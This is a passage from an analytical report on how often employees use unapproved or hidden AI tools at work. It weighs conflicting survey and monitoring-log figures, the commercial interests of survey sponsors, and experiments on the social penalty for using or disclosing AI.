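Reports of the 2026 survey also disagree about whether its percentages refer to all workers or only to AI users. EconoTimes gives the share who pay for their own tools as 17% of generative AI users, which is about 11% of workers, while ITHome gives it as one in six employees. ITHome also reports that 31% of everyone surveyed use AI without their employer's knowledge, which would mean that about half of all AI users are hiding it. TechRadar gives the 31% as a share of AI users, which is more likely to be right because EconoTimes uses the same base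 for the 17% figure. Deloitte also reported 31% in 2024, but that was the share who paid for a tool, so the two figures are not comparable.

Deloitte Ireland's *Nearly two-thirds (65%) of employees use free external GenAI in work* (2026) reports that 65% of employees use free tools or pay for the tool themselves, and that "only 35%" have an employer who pays. The base for these percentages is missing, but they add up to exactly 100%, so the 65% must be a share of AI users unless all the respondents used AI at work.

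### Tools the employer never supplied

Deloitte Ireland's 65% figure also measures who pays for the tools, not whether the employer approves of them. The same survey found that 46% of companies encourage the use of generative AI. If a company encourages AI but buys no licences, an employee who uses a free chatbot with its support is still counted in the 65%.

Resume Now's 76% has the same weakness. Just over half of its respondents (52%) said that their employer supplies no AI tools or only free, publicly available ones, so most of them had to find a tool themselves if they wanted to use AI. Even if all 52% did so, another 24% of the sample must have used their own tools although their employer supplied something better than a free chatbot. These workers make up at least half of the people with such employer-supplied tools, and at least about a third of the 76%. These figures don't show whether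 their employers objected.

Salesforce's wording, "without formal approval", also covers more than breaking a ban. In its 2023 poll, 52% of UK workers said their company had no policy on generative AI, and 39% of those whose company had one said it held no strong opinion. Few of these employers can have formally approved anything. This may have changed less since then than one would expect. Henley Business School's *New survey finds AI acceptance on the rise but workers remain overwhelmed* reports that 60% of the 2,900 full-time UK workers it surveyed in 2026 said their employer had no AI guidelines or that they were unsure whether it did.

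BlackFog asked about approval directly and found that 49% of respondents used unapproved AI tools. That figure may or may not include the 34% who used free versions of approved tools. A definition based on accounts would count both groups, so the total could be anywhere from 49%, if the groups overlap completely, to 83%, if they don't overlap at all. BlackFog also found that 51% had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval or oversight. This is slightly more than the share who used unapproved tools, so at least a few people must have connected approved ones.

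Some pollsters ask workers about other employees' AI use instead of their own. In Deloitte's 2024 survey, 17% of generative AI users thought "a great deal" of UK employees used it without explicit approval, and 45% thought "a fair amount" did, as Digit reported. Respondents don't have to admit to unapproved use themselves, but their answers only show how common they believe it is. The combined 62% therefore shouldn't be listed with estimates of how many people use unapproved tools.

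### Office staff, large companies and keen respondents

Differences in wording do not fully explain the figures in the table. PagerDuty's respondents had to know that company policy did not permit the tool, which is a narrower condition than Deloitte's "would disapprove of". On wording alone, PagerDuty should have one of the lowest figures, but it found two-thirds (66%, according to Udinmwen), while Deloitte found almost one in ten.

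PagerDuty surveyed only office professionals, whereas Deloitte's sample of UK workers presumably also included drivers, nurses and shelf stackers. This must account for some of the difference, but probably not most of it. Even if half of all workers had office jobs and every rule-breaker in Deloitte's survey was among them, the share of rule-breakers among office staff would be about 20%, less than a third of PagerDuty's figure.

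PagerDuty's other results are a reason for caution. TechRadar reports that 53% had received informal guidance or feedback telling them to stop, and 48% had faced formal consequences such as official warnings or disciplinary action. The second figure means almost half of office professionals if it covers everyone surveyed, or about a third if it covers only the two-thirds who broke the policy. Both shares seem high for an ordinary workplace. In Britain, Ailie Murray, an employment partner at the law firm Travers Smith, told Bloomberg that businesses were increasingly concerned about unauthorised AI use but that it was "early days". TechRadar doesn't name the country PagerDuty surveyed, and practice may differ elsewhere. But it seems more likely that the sample was unusual, or that respondents used "formal consequences" loosely, than that a third of office staff have had a warning.

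TechRadar's headline, meanwhile, has "most of us" using unauthorised tools. The article itself is about office professionals.

BlackFog surveyed only people at companies with more than 500 employees, which could have raised or lowered the share using unapproved tools. Large companies are more likely to keep a list of approved products, which makes any other tool unapproved, but they are also more likely to provide a decent chatbot, which may reduce the need for other tools. BlackFog's respondents also used AI more often than the workers in Deloitte's survey, with 86% using it at least weekly compared with almost half.

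If everyone who used unapproved tools in BlackFog's survey used AI weekly, they made up 57% of its weekly users (49 ÷ 86). At that rate, in a workforce where a little under half use AI weekly, about 27% of all workers would use unapproved tools, rather than 49%. The assumption is crude, and American employees may use AI more than British ones, but differences in AI use between samples could still change the result by 20 points or more, as much as the gap between Microsoft's "ever" and "weekly" figures.

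The sponsors have a commercial interest in the subject. BlackFog sells products that stop data from leaving a company. Okta's senior vice president followed the 52% figure by recommending "identity-centric controls", the kind of product Okta sells. PagerDuty's chief technology officer wanted to direct staff towards "proven platforms that offer governance and automation", and Microsoft's UK chief executive concluded that "only enterprise-grade AI" gives employees and employers what they need. Deloitte, which produced the lowest figure in the table, also has an interest because it advises companies on adopting AI.

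A survey's sponsor can get a striking number without tampering with the answers, either by asking a broad question or by asking several and publicising the highest result. Deloitte's survey produced both higher and lower figures, and news outlets led with different ones. Telecompaper's *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers* opens with the money workers spend on AI and the "almost one third" who use it without their employers knowing. Bloomberg opened with a figure of almost one in ten.

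### Senior staff

Managers appear in most of these polls as the people who have to deal with unapproved tools, but they may also be among the most willing to use them. In BlackFog's survey, 69% of respondents at president or C-level (such as chief executives and finance chiefs) believed that speed matters more than privacy or security, as did 66% of directors and senior vice presidents. Only 38% of junior executives and 37% of administrative staff agreed.

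These differences are probably too large to be due to chance. SecurityBrief UK does not give the number of people at each level, but even with only 100 in each group, the margin of error on a gap of 32 points would be about 13 points. It is less certain that the people in the top group were really top executives. Companies with more than 500 staff have few top executives, who have little reason to fill in surveys. If BlackFog found its respondents through an online panel, some may have overstated their seniority.

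The question is also about attitudes, so it doesn't establish that senior people use more unapproved tools. They plausibly might, because a junior employee who wants a new chatbot has to ask somebody, while a director may treat their own decision to use it as approval, even though the IT department could still consider it unapproved. Senior staff also tend to handle more sensitive material, such as salaries, contracts and redundancy plans, so the same rate of unapproved use would matter more among them.

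Senior leaders seem only slightly more confident in their knowledge of AI than other workers. In PagerDuty's survey, 77% of senior leaders believed they knew AI better than their company's technology teams, as did 72% of workers. Most of Deloitte's UK respondents, though, said their company's leaders had a poor or non-existent understanding of AI.

### Whether the share is rising

The rise across these polls, from Salesforce's 14% of workers in 2023 to BlackFog's 49% in January 2026, mostly reflects differences in sponsor, country and question. Measuring a trend would require asking the same kind of people the same question more than once.

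Deloitte's Trust ID series comes closest to the UK finding. Its *Trust ID Workforce AI Report Q3 2025* (2025) found that 43% of workers with generative AI available at work broke their employer's AI policies by using unapproved generative AI. Deloitte collected those answers between May and July 2025, and the figure fell to 37% in the next wave, from August to October. Even if only 5,000 people answered the question in each wave, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2 points, so the 6-point fall is unlikely to be chance.

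However, the share of workers with generative AI available at work also fell, from 72% to 68%, so the percentages for the two waves have different bases. As a share of all workers, those who had generative AI available at work and used an unapproved tool fell from about 31% to about 25%, so unapproved use went down by either measure. Employers may have improved their own tools or approved more of the ones people were already using, and overall use of generative AI also fell, from 71% to 69%. Two waves three months apart are too few to choose between these explanations or to be sure that the fall continued. Neither measure counts unapproved use by workers whose employers offer no AI.

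Microsoft reports that the share of UK employees who felt optimistic, excited or confident about AI rose from 34% in January 2025 to 57% in October. The January figure came from data gathered for a different report, and part of the rise could easily come from that change of study. Henley Business School repeated its question in two successive years and found that optimism about AI at work rose only from 56% to 58%, though its periods and wording differ from Microsoft's. Microsoft's announcement gives no earlier figure for the use of unapproved tools.

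Deloitte Ireland's survey, now in its third year, shows an even larger change. In 2024, 90% of employees reported a lack of guidance or policies on generative AI, and in 2025 only 19% said that their company had none. Irish employers may well have introduced policies in that time, but a change of 71 points in a year suggests that the question changed too. "A lack of guidance" could include employees who had a policy but found it useless.

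A company paid for every poll in the table, and none of the figures is an official statistic. A statistical office could select workers at random from a list of addresses and follow up with those who didn't reply, so that people with no interest in AI were as likely to be counted as enthusiasts. Universities don't sell security software, so they lack that commercial interest in the results. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) presents the first results of a tracker on attitudes to AI and work. The polling company Opinium surveyed the public, young people, university students and employers for it in April 2026. The researchers weighted the student sample by characteristics such as gender and age, but weighting of this kind, like quotas, does not correct for a sample with too many AI enthusiasts.

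Deloitte's survey will probably be the most useful series for the UK. Deloitte surveyed 25,000 workers between 7 May and 10 June 2026 and plans to repeat the survey every six months, according to Telecompaper. With samples of that size, even a one-percentage-point change in the share of workers who use banned or disapproved tools would exceed the margin of error, provided that Deloitte keeps the question the same.

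## What computer and network records show

Usage records are logs of what people do on company devices, browsers and networks. They avoid some problems of polls, because workers don't have to remember what they did or admit to it. Security companies collect the logs for the employers that buy their products, and several publish totals across all their customers. These totals are good evidence of how many people open an AI tool, and some also show whether people log in with a personal or a company account. They seldom show whether the employer had approved the tool, because approval depends on a policy or a manager's decision that isn't in the log.

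### How software records AI use

Suppose again that a retail worker pastes a customer list into ChatGPT, this time on a work laptop. The employer could have a record of it from a browser extension, a network gateway or monitoring software on the laptop.

A browser extension is a small program that runs inside the browser, so it can capture the site's address, the account and the pasted text before the browser encrypts them. The data security company Cyberhaven uses one to identify which account an employee has logged in to, according to its *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026). An extension misses AI programs that run outside the browser, such as desktop apps. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report Six-Month Update* (2026) found that the number of people using the Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot desktop apps rose by 43% between January and June 2026.

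A network gateway is a server through which the employer routes its laptops' internet traffic. It covers every program on the laptop, but the traffic is encrypted, so the gateway has to decrypt it before the employer can learn much more than the name of the site. The gateway company Netskope explains in its 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report* that a person chatting in a browser connects to chatgpt.com, while scripts and AI agents that use OpenAI's models connect to api.openai.com. The name may not distinguish an employee's homemade script from a tool built by the IT department. AI features inside other software are even harder to spot, and Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations* describes them as invisible to many security programmes.

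Monitoring software on a worker's laptop can log which program or web page is on the screen and for how long. Some products also track files and copied text. A basic log would show that the worker had ChatGPT open for twenty minutes, but not which account they used or what they pasted.

Many employers add data loss prevention (DLP), software that looks for confidential material leaving the company. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* explains that older DLP software matches known files and fixed patterns in email, uploads and file transfers. It could probably recognise a column of email addresses, but would be less likely to catch a worker describing an unannounced product to a chatbot in a few sentences.

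None of this software covers a worker's own phone on a mobile connection, or a home computer. If the worker photographs the spreadsheet and uploads the picture from a phone, the employer has no record of it. If the worker emails the spreadsheet home, the employer has a record of the email but not of what happens next. The IT services company Nasstar warns in *Shadow AI triples in a year* that bans push staff onto personal devices. If so, an employer's records could show AI use falling when it had only moved to those devices. The amount of unrecorded use is unknown, since any measurement would have to rely on asking people.

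### Verizon's 45%

The most widely quoted usage records are in the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which the American telecoms company Verizon compiles from the data of almost a hundred contributors. The report found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier. Regular use means opening an AI platform at least once every 15 days. The figure covers all such use, "authorized or not", so it includes employees who use only the tools their employer has approved.

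Nasstar wrongly wrote in its headline that 45% of employees use "unapproved tools at work", although its article begins with the correct description. The mistake goes back to Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Verizon wrote in the opening summary that the use of unapproved "shadow AI" had tripled to 45%, but further down it gave the same figure for frequent use of AI tools in general. The trade publication Verdict also reported that the share of employees using shadow AI had risen from 15% to 45%.

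Verizon's figure for accounts is closer to the subject. It found that 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts, compared with 72% the year before. If these are shares of the regular users, the share of all employees who regularly used AI and did so through a non-corporate account was

0.67 × 0.45 ≈ 30%,

up from 0.72 × 0.15 ≈ 11%. The share of users on such accounts fell slightly, but the number of people on them nearly tripled because so many more people were using AI.

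Verizon's one figure on unapproved use is that, at the average company, more than 15% of users had unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers. These extensions often collect the contents of the page for context, which can include pages on internal company sites. A worker who installed one to correct spelling might not think of it as an AI tool, so might not mention it in a poll.

The increase from 15% to 45% is uncertain because the two years may cover different employers. Verizon acknowledges that contributors come and go and that this affects its data. It also says that this kind of data tends to come from fewer sources than its records of security incidents, and it doesn't give the number of employers behind the 45%. Netskope, which isn't on Verizon's list of contributors, also found that the number of people using AI tripled in a year, which makes it more likely that the growth was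 real.

### The move to company accounts

Netskope's figures come from its own customers between October 2024 and October 2025. Over that period, the share of generative AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, and the share with company accounts rose from 25% to 62%. Some people used both, as ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* points out in its account of the 47%. Separating them gives a clearer picture:

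| Accounts used | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 74% | 38% |
| Company only | 21% | 53% |
| Both | 4% | 9% |

The number of AI users at the average organisation tripled over the year, so the number using personal accounts probably rose even though their share fell from 78% to 47%. A company that began with 100 AI users would have had 78 using personal accounts. A year later it would have had 300 AI users, with 141 using personal accounts, an increase of about 80%. This calculation is rough because Netskope may have worked out the growth and the shares from different averages.

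Most of the growth, however, was in company accounts. In the same example, the number of people using only a company account rose from 21 to 159, and this increase made up more than two-thirds of the 200 new users. Employers were evidently supplying AI tools quickly, and staff were using them.

The share of people who use both a personal and a company account rose from 4% to 9%, but far more people had a company account by the end. Of those who did, 16% also used a personal account at the start and about 15% at the end. This makes the rise weaker evidence for Netskope's view that company tools still lack features or convenience. For most people, a company account seems to have replaced the personal one throughout the year. In Europe, 15% of AI users still switch between the two, according to Help Net Security's article on a separate Netskope report.

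The shares are also smaller as a proportion of the whole workforce. Only 15% of people at Netskope's average customer used an AI app in a given month. If 47% of those users used a personal account, they made up about 7% of the workforce, compared with 30% on Verizon's figures. Netskope counted use over a month and Verizon over 15 days, so Netskope's number should have been higher. The two companies must therefore be observing different employers or counting different things as AI use.

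### A small group of heavy users

A poll counts someone who used an unapproved tool once the same as someone who uses one all day. Records from Redflags, a company that shows staff security prompts on their screens, suggest how much AI use varies between employees in Britain. In its 2025 data from 44 organisations, 3% of employees produced 18% of all AI activity, according to IT Security Guru's *One in 33 Employees Is Driving Nearly a Fifth of All Workplace* (2026). They averaged 235 AI "events" each, compared with 35 for a typical colleague. The article doesn't define an event. If the counts cover the full year, the heavy users had about one event per working day and typical colleagues had fewer than one a week.

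Redflags also reported that visits to AI sites rose by 43% in 2025. The number of companies monitoring AI use rose by 91% in the same period, so some of the increase in visits may come from counting visits that were previously missed.

The browser security company LayerX reported a similar concentration in its *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026). The average user had 36 AI conversations, but half of users had 12 or fewer, and the top 5% had at least 144. The top 5% therefore accounted for at least a fifth of all conversations (5% × 144 ÷ 36), and the less active half for at most a sixth (50% × 12 ÷ 36).

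These figures cover approved and unapproved use together. If unapproved use is distributed the same way, a headline figure like KnowBe4's is a poor guide to how much work passes through unapproved tools. An employer that persuaded the less active half of users to stop would halve the headline figure but remove at most a sixth of the conversations. Moving the most active 5% to an approved tool would remove more conversations but barely change the headline figure. Neither the number of users nor the number of conversations measures harm, because an occasional user might paste in the customer list while a heavy user mostly rewrites emails.

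### What an account or a visit leaves open

All of these figures describe the customers of companies that sell monitoring or security products. These employers may have stricter rules than most, which would reduce unapproved use, or may have bought the software because they already had a problem. AI use also varies between them, from as few as 2.5% of employees at the most cautious companies in Cyberhaven's sample of 222 to 71% at those with the highest adoption. A vendor with more technology firms among its customers would get a higher average.

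LayerX found that 62% of ChatGPT conversations took place through personal identities, while Cyberhaven found that 32% of ChatGPT usage was on personal accounts. Differences between the two companies' customers probably explain much of this gap, though the companies may also count usage differently. The gap is wide enough that neither figure should be treated as typical.

Cyberhaven also turned a share of usage into a share of employees. In its list of key findings, it says "one-third of employees" use personal accounts to reach AI tools, but the 32% in the report itself is a share of ChatGPT usage. Only about a third of employees at the median company used AI tools at all, so the key finding would be true there only if practically every AI user were on a personal account.

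A personal account isn't always a sign of unapproved use either. The employer may be happy with it, or the worker may be using it on a work laptop to plan a holiday. Pollsters can ask whether the use was for work, but a log of the account isn't enough to tell. Unapproved use can also be mistaken for approved use, because a work email address doesn't guarantee a company contract. LayerX found that 14% of conversations under corporate identities ran on personal licences. Adding these to the 47% of conversations under personal identities brings the share outside a company licence to about 55%, which matches KnowBe4's headline figure only by coincidence. Akamai, which has bought LayerX, wrongly gives the 14% as a share of all AI conversations, when the correct share is just under 8%.

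Some vendors don't look at which accounts employees use. Prodoscore (2026), which sells productivity-monitoring software, analysed 72 companies and found nearly 50 AI tools in use. Almost three times as many employees used ChatGPT as Microsoft Copilot, and they spent nearly five times as many hours on it. Prodoscore classed ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as consumer tools outside the IT department's control, which would make them shadow AI wherever staff use them. But employers can buy company accounts for all three, and LayerX found that 62% of Gemini conversations used a corporate identity. Prodoscore's figures are reasonable evidence of which products workers prefer, but they don't show how much of the use is unapproved.

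People can also visit an AI site without leaking data. At the average organisation in Netskope's data, 3% of generative AI users broke a data policy each month, for example by sending source code or customers' personal details. That figure is probably too low, because half of organisations have no enforceable data policy for AI apps and so detect no violations. Estimates of how often people enter sensitive data depend heavily on how it is defined. LayerX, which used categories such as personal and financial data, found it in 6.5% of conversations, while Cyberhaven, which used each customer's own rules, found it in 39.7% of interactions. Both figures include company accounts, where the employer may have approved the tool to hold the data.

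### Polls and records on the same base

The records don't agree on how many employees use AI, but polls and records are not obviously at odds on that point. In August 2026, 32% of US employees told Gallup that they used AI regularly, which is well within the range of the records:

| Source | Period | Employees using AI | Use of personal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Year to October 2025 | 45%, at least every 15 days | 67% of AI users |
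| Netskope | October 2024 to October 2025 | 15% in a month | 47% of AI users |
| LayerX | Published 2026 | 18% in a week, 30% in a month | 47% of conversations |
| Cyberhaven | June 2026; accounts, 2025 | 38% | 32% of ChatGPT usage |
| ActivTrak | Second quarter of 2026 | 43% | Not given |

The ActivTrak figure adds up three levels of use among 120,620 workers whose computers the company monitors: 27% consulted AI for information, 14% had it carry out tasks, and 2% had built it into several steps of their work. In another report from the same year, ActivTrak counted 80% of employees as AI users, according to HRTech Cube's *ActivTrak Study Finds AI Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It*. Different samples may explain some of the gap, but the threshold for counting someone as a user probably matters too. LayerX's figure rises from 18% to 48% when the period measured grows from a week to more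 than three months.

Computer and network records and polls give fairly similar figures for AI users. In the records, 47% (Netskope) and 67% (Verizon) used personal or non-corporate accounts. In the polls, 37% of AI users worldwide found at least some of their own tools (KnowBe4), 46% in the UK used free ones (Deloitte), and over half in 14 countries lacked formal approval (Salesforce). None of these figures measures unapproved use exactly, but together they suggest that about a third to two-thirds of AI users use at least some tools or accounts that their employer doesn't provide.

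Computer and network records put unapproved AI use at about 7% (Netskope) to 30% (Verizon) of all employees. KnowBe4's less publicised UK figure, the 21% who don't always use official tools, is within that range. Its 55% figure, BlackFog's 49% and Microsoft's 71% are all above it.

The 55% is particularly hard to reconcile with Cyberhaven's data. In June 2026, the month KnowBe4 announced the figure, 38% of employees used any AI web app on the devices Cyberhaven monitors, and 32% did at companies with more than 1,500 staff. Even if all of the 38% had used an unapproved tool, reaching 55% would require another 17% of employees to have used one only on private devices or in programs Cyberhaven doesn't count. If only 47% of those AI users had, as Netskope's account figures would suggest, the group missing from Cyberhaven's data would be about 37% of all employees.

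Cyberhaven's records could miss a good deal of AI use on phones and home computers, and its customers are not a sample of British employers. But to account for the 55%, the hidden group would have to be about as big as the entire group Cyberhaven can observe. The figure would be much easier to reconcile with the records if it were a share of AI users rather than of all employees.

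## Why workers use unapproved tools and sometimes hide it

Many workers use an unapproved AI tool because it is the one they already know. In Microsoft's UK poll of October 2025, 41% said they were used to consumer AI tools in their personal lives, and 28% said their company did not provide an approved option. The two reasons overlap, because a worker whose employer supplies no chatbot will probably open the one they use at home.

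Other workers have an approved tool but find it inadequate. In a survey of more than 1,000 US employees by the security news site Cybernews, reported in Journal of Accountancy, 52% said their employer provided approved AI tools and only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. If the 33% is a share of the 52%, as seems likely, about 17% of all employees had an approved tool that fully met their needs. Since 59% used unapproved tools, at least 42% of all employees did so without such a tool. They were at least seven in ten of those using unapproved tools.

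However, "fully" is a high standard that few people would say any software meets. An imperfect approved tool may make unapproved use more likely, but by the same arithmetic, at least 24% of employees lacked a fully adequate approved tool and still didn't use an unapproved one.

The evidence on deadlines is less direct, because KnowBe4's question about time pressure concerned security mistakes in general. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) describes the pressure more concretely, through interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals. One participant couldn't press "a bunch of buttons" to find a chat message during a meeting while colleagues were waiting. Some worked at companies that banned generative AI completely, and three used it anyway, on personal laptops to protect themselves. They felt they had to choose between breaking the rule and working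 more slowly than their colleagues. The interviews show that some people who break a ban have weighed the decision carefully, though not how common such cases are.

### Managers who know and allow it

In the Cybernews survey, 57% of employees using unapproved tools said their direct manager knew and supported it. Journal of Accountancy's wording is unclear about whether the 57% covers everyone who used such tools or only the three-quarters who had put possibly sensitive information into them. If it covers only the smaller group, the result is more worrying, because the managers were supporting people who had shared such information.

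In the survey, 93% of executives and senior managers used unapproved tools themselves, so managers have little reason to object when their staff do the same. One participant in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, who sometimes supervised others, had "turned a blind eye" a few times and expected to keep doing so as long as people used AI responsibly and it seemed to improve their work.

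Only 10% of employees in the Cybernews survey said their company strictly prohibited unapproved AI tools, while 16% said it actively encouraged them, 23% said it had no official policy, and 16% didn't know whether it had one. Even if everyone under a strict ban had broken it, they would make up only about one in six of the people using unapproved tools (10 ÷ 59).

A manager's support doesn't mean the employer has approved a tool, since a team leader may have no authority to approve software that handles customer data. The 57% figure is also based on workers' own reports, and they may have mistaken a manager's silence for support.

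### Unapproved tools and hidden AI use

News reports often use "secret" to describe both using unapproved AI tools and hiding AI use. But a worker can use an unapproved tool openly, or hide their use of a chatbot that the employer pays for. The headline on Udinmwen's PagerDuty article merges the two behaviours, since the poll measured knowingly breaking a policy, which workers can do without hiding it.

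Coverage of a 2025 poll by the software company Ivanti shows how easily using unapproved tools is confused with hiding their use. According to ITPro's *Almost a third of workers are covertly using AI at work*, almost half of office workers used AI tools their employer didn't provide, "with nearly a third keeping it a secret". The headline treats this as a third of all workers, but it could mean a third of those using outside tools, in which case only about 15% of office workers would be hiding their use.

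The reasons workers gave in the Ivanti poll for hiding their AI use have little to do with whether the tool was approved, since they could all apply to someone using the company's own chatbot. Of those who gave reasons, 36% liked having a secret advantage, three in ten worried that their job might be cut, and over a quarter didn't want people to question their ability.

A larger survey also suggests that a good deal of hidden AI use breaks no rule. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. If both percentages describe the same group of respondents, at least 17% hid their AI use without breaking a policy. The share who both hid their use and broke a policy could be anywhere from 5% to 44%.

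### How colleagues judge people who use AI

Researchers can poll workers on why they hide AI use, and run experiments to test whether their fears are justified. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four such experiments, which *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes in detail.

In the first experiment, 497 people imagined completing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those in the AI group expected their managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent. They also said they would be less likely to tell anyone which tool they had used.

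The second experiment suggests they were right to expect this. The researchers gave 1,215 people short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, from another source, or not at all. Participants rated the employees with AI help as lazier and less competent, diligent and independent than the others. The result held across 384 descriptions that varied the employee's age, gender and occupation.

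For the third study, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Another 1,718 acted as hiring managers, choosing between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well the chosen candidate had done, so choosing out of prejudice could reduce it. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it often were more likely to choose daily users.

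The fourth experiment, with 1,006 people, found that the task also matters. Evaluators saw AI users as a worse fit for manual work such as taking handwritten notes, but as slightly better suited to a digital task such as sending personalised emails.

Participants in all four experiments were recruited online, and those judging an employee had never met the person. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker when the evaluator knows the employee. It may also shrink as more managers use AI, given the hiring results. None of the experiments compared approved with unapproved tools, so they provide evidence only about why people hide AI use in general.

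In a separate experiment, *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers review identical code, varying only the description of how its author had produced it. Reviewers who believed the author had used AI rated that person's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was greater for women and older workers, whereas Reif and colleagues found no difference by age or gender. Judging someone in their own profession may have brought out stereotypes in the engineers that a general online sample applied less strongly, but neither study tested this.

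### The cost of admitting it

Workers who expect a penalty may also lose people's trust if they admit to using AI. *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports that disclosing AI use reduced trust in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives three of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

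The journal article *The transparency dilemma* (2025) found that disclosing AI use still lowered trust when the disclosure was framed differently and when people already knew about the AI use. Trust also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. An employer that simply orders staff to label AI-assisted work would therefore be asking them to accept being trusted less.

Staying silent has a cost as well, because trust falls even further if someone else exposes the AI use later, as University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* explains. Suppose that disclosure costs a worker *d* in trust, exposure costs *e*, and the chance of exposure is *q*. A worker who cares only about trust does better by staying silent if

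*q* × *e* < *d*.

If exposure harmed a worker twice as much as disclosure, staying silent would be the better choice whenever the chance of exposure was below one half. Most uses of AI leave no obvious sign, so a worker could reasonably expect the chance to be much lower than that. This makes concealment a sensible choice for the worker, even though exposure is the worst outcome.

Schilke and Reimann found the loss of trust even among people who used AI frequently, while Reif and colleagues found that frequent users were less likely to think AI users lazy. The two results are compatible, since someone can consider a colleague hard-working and still trust a report less because a chatbot helped write it. But they lead to different forecasts. If the penalty depends mainly on familiarity, it should fade as AI use spreads, but the University of Arizona leaves open whether the loss of trust will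 fade.

As with the hiring experiments, these results concern disclosing AI use in general. Someone who admits to using an unapproved tool might lose more trust or face disciplinary action, but the experiments didn't measure that.

### Using less AI when someone is watching

Those experiments mostly involve judgements about other people. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) tested whether workers change their behaviour in a paid job. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork, a website where companies recruit remote workers, and kept the data from 449.

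Each freelancer sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. They chose a category first, then saw a recommendation from an AI system they knew was right 85% of the time. If it disagreed with them, they could keep their answer or switch. The job paid $10, and an HR specialist's scores influenced who would be invited back at double the rate.

For a randomly chosen third of the freelancers, Almog let the specialist see only the percentage of their final answers that were correct. For the rest, the specialist could also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the freelancers knew what the specialist would see and that the specialist had instructions to judge only who would be most accurate at the same AI-assisted task.

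| | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Correct final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The freelancers whose AI use was visible were no better at deciding when to ignore the AI than those whose use was private. In a simulation, Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the private group's switches, and that group's accuracy gain from the AI fell to almost exactly that of the observed group.

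His model of the decision is simple. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever their confidence in their own answer, *p*, is no higher than the AI's accuracy, *κ*. If switching also looks bad, the worker switches only when

*p* ≤ *κ* − *λ*,

where *λ* is the penalty the worker expects for relying on AI, measured in accuracy. With *κ* at 85% and *λ* at, say, 10 percentage points, a worker who was 80% sure would keep their own answer even though the AI was more likely to be right.

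The workers did penalise each other for relying on AI. Almog asked returning freelancers to score other workers' profiles and tied their payment to picking accurate workers. Each extra percentage point of accuracy added about 1 point to a profile's score, and each percentage point of AI use took off 0.36. The freelancers under observation gave up 2.7 points of accuracy and reduced their AI use by 4.3 points, which would have lowered their score by about 1.2 points even after accounting for the smaller AI penalty (−2.7 + 0.36 × 4.3). They seem to have overestimated the penalty or wanted to look independent for its own sake. An earlier online experiment by Almog (2025) supports the second explanation, because participants disregarded AI advice to protect their image even when it had no effect on their pay.

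Telling the freelancers that the specialist already knew about their good track record made no difference. They apparently feared looking unsure of themselves. When choosing a trait for their public feedback, 25.8% of those who expected the feedback to mention their AI use picked confidence in their own judgement, compared with 11.9% of those whose AI use was private.

The employer provided the AI in this experiment, so the results concern permitted use. Participants could not hide that use, because the software recorded every switch. In an office where managers can read the company chatbot's logs, a worker who wants to look capable can instead ask questions through a personal account on a phone. The wish to hide permitted AI use could therefore lead to unapproved use, even at an employer with a good approved tool. This is an inference from the experiment, which gave participants no such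 alternative.

A further experiment is at least consistent with it. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) found that people doing a real work task online were more likely to use outside tools, including chatbots, when they knew an AI system would judge the result instead of a human. They may have felt less embarrassed in front of a machine or thought it would be easier to satisfy.

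### What people admit in a survey

If people hide AI use from colleagues, they may also hide it from pollsters. Ling, Kale and Imas tested this with 338 university students in *Underreporting of AI use*, presented at a 2026 conference. They used indirect questioning, in which people answer for themselves and then for others like them. About 60% of the students said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. Since the students were one another's peers, the two figures should have been close.

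When the researchers asked students to explain the gap, most pointed to shame and to worries about seeming unable to do the work, according to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?*. If the 90% figure is correct, a third of the students who used AI denied it (30 ÷ 90). But students may have overestimated how many of their peers used AI, in which case fewer were hiding it. The explanations are the students' own interpretations of the result, so they don't show how much of the gap each cause accounts for.

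The study looked at students hiding AI use of any kind, and students have worries about cheating that most employees don't. Still, it gives a rough idea of how far off a workplace poll might be. If a third of employees who use unapproved tools denied it, KnowBe4's 21% for the UK would correspond to a true share of about 32%. That would be serious underreporting, but the share would still be well below the 55% in the headline.

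### Hiding from some people and not others

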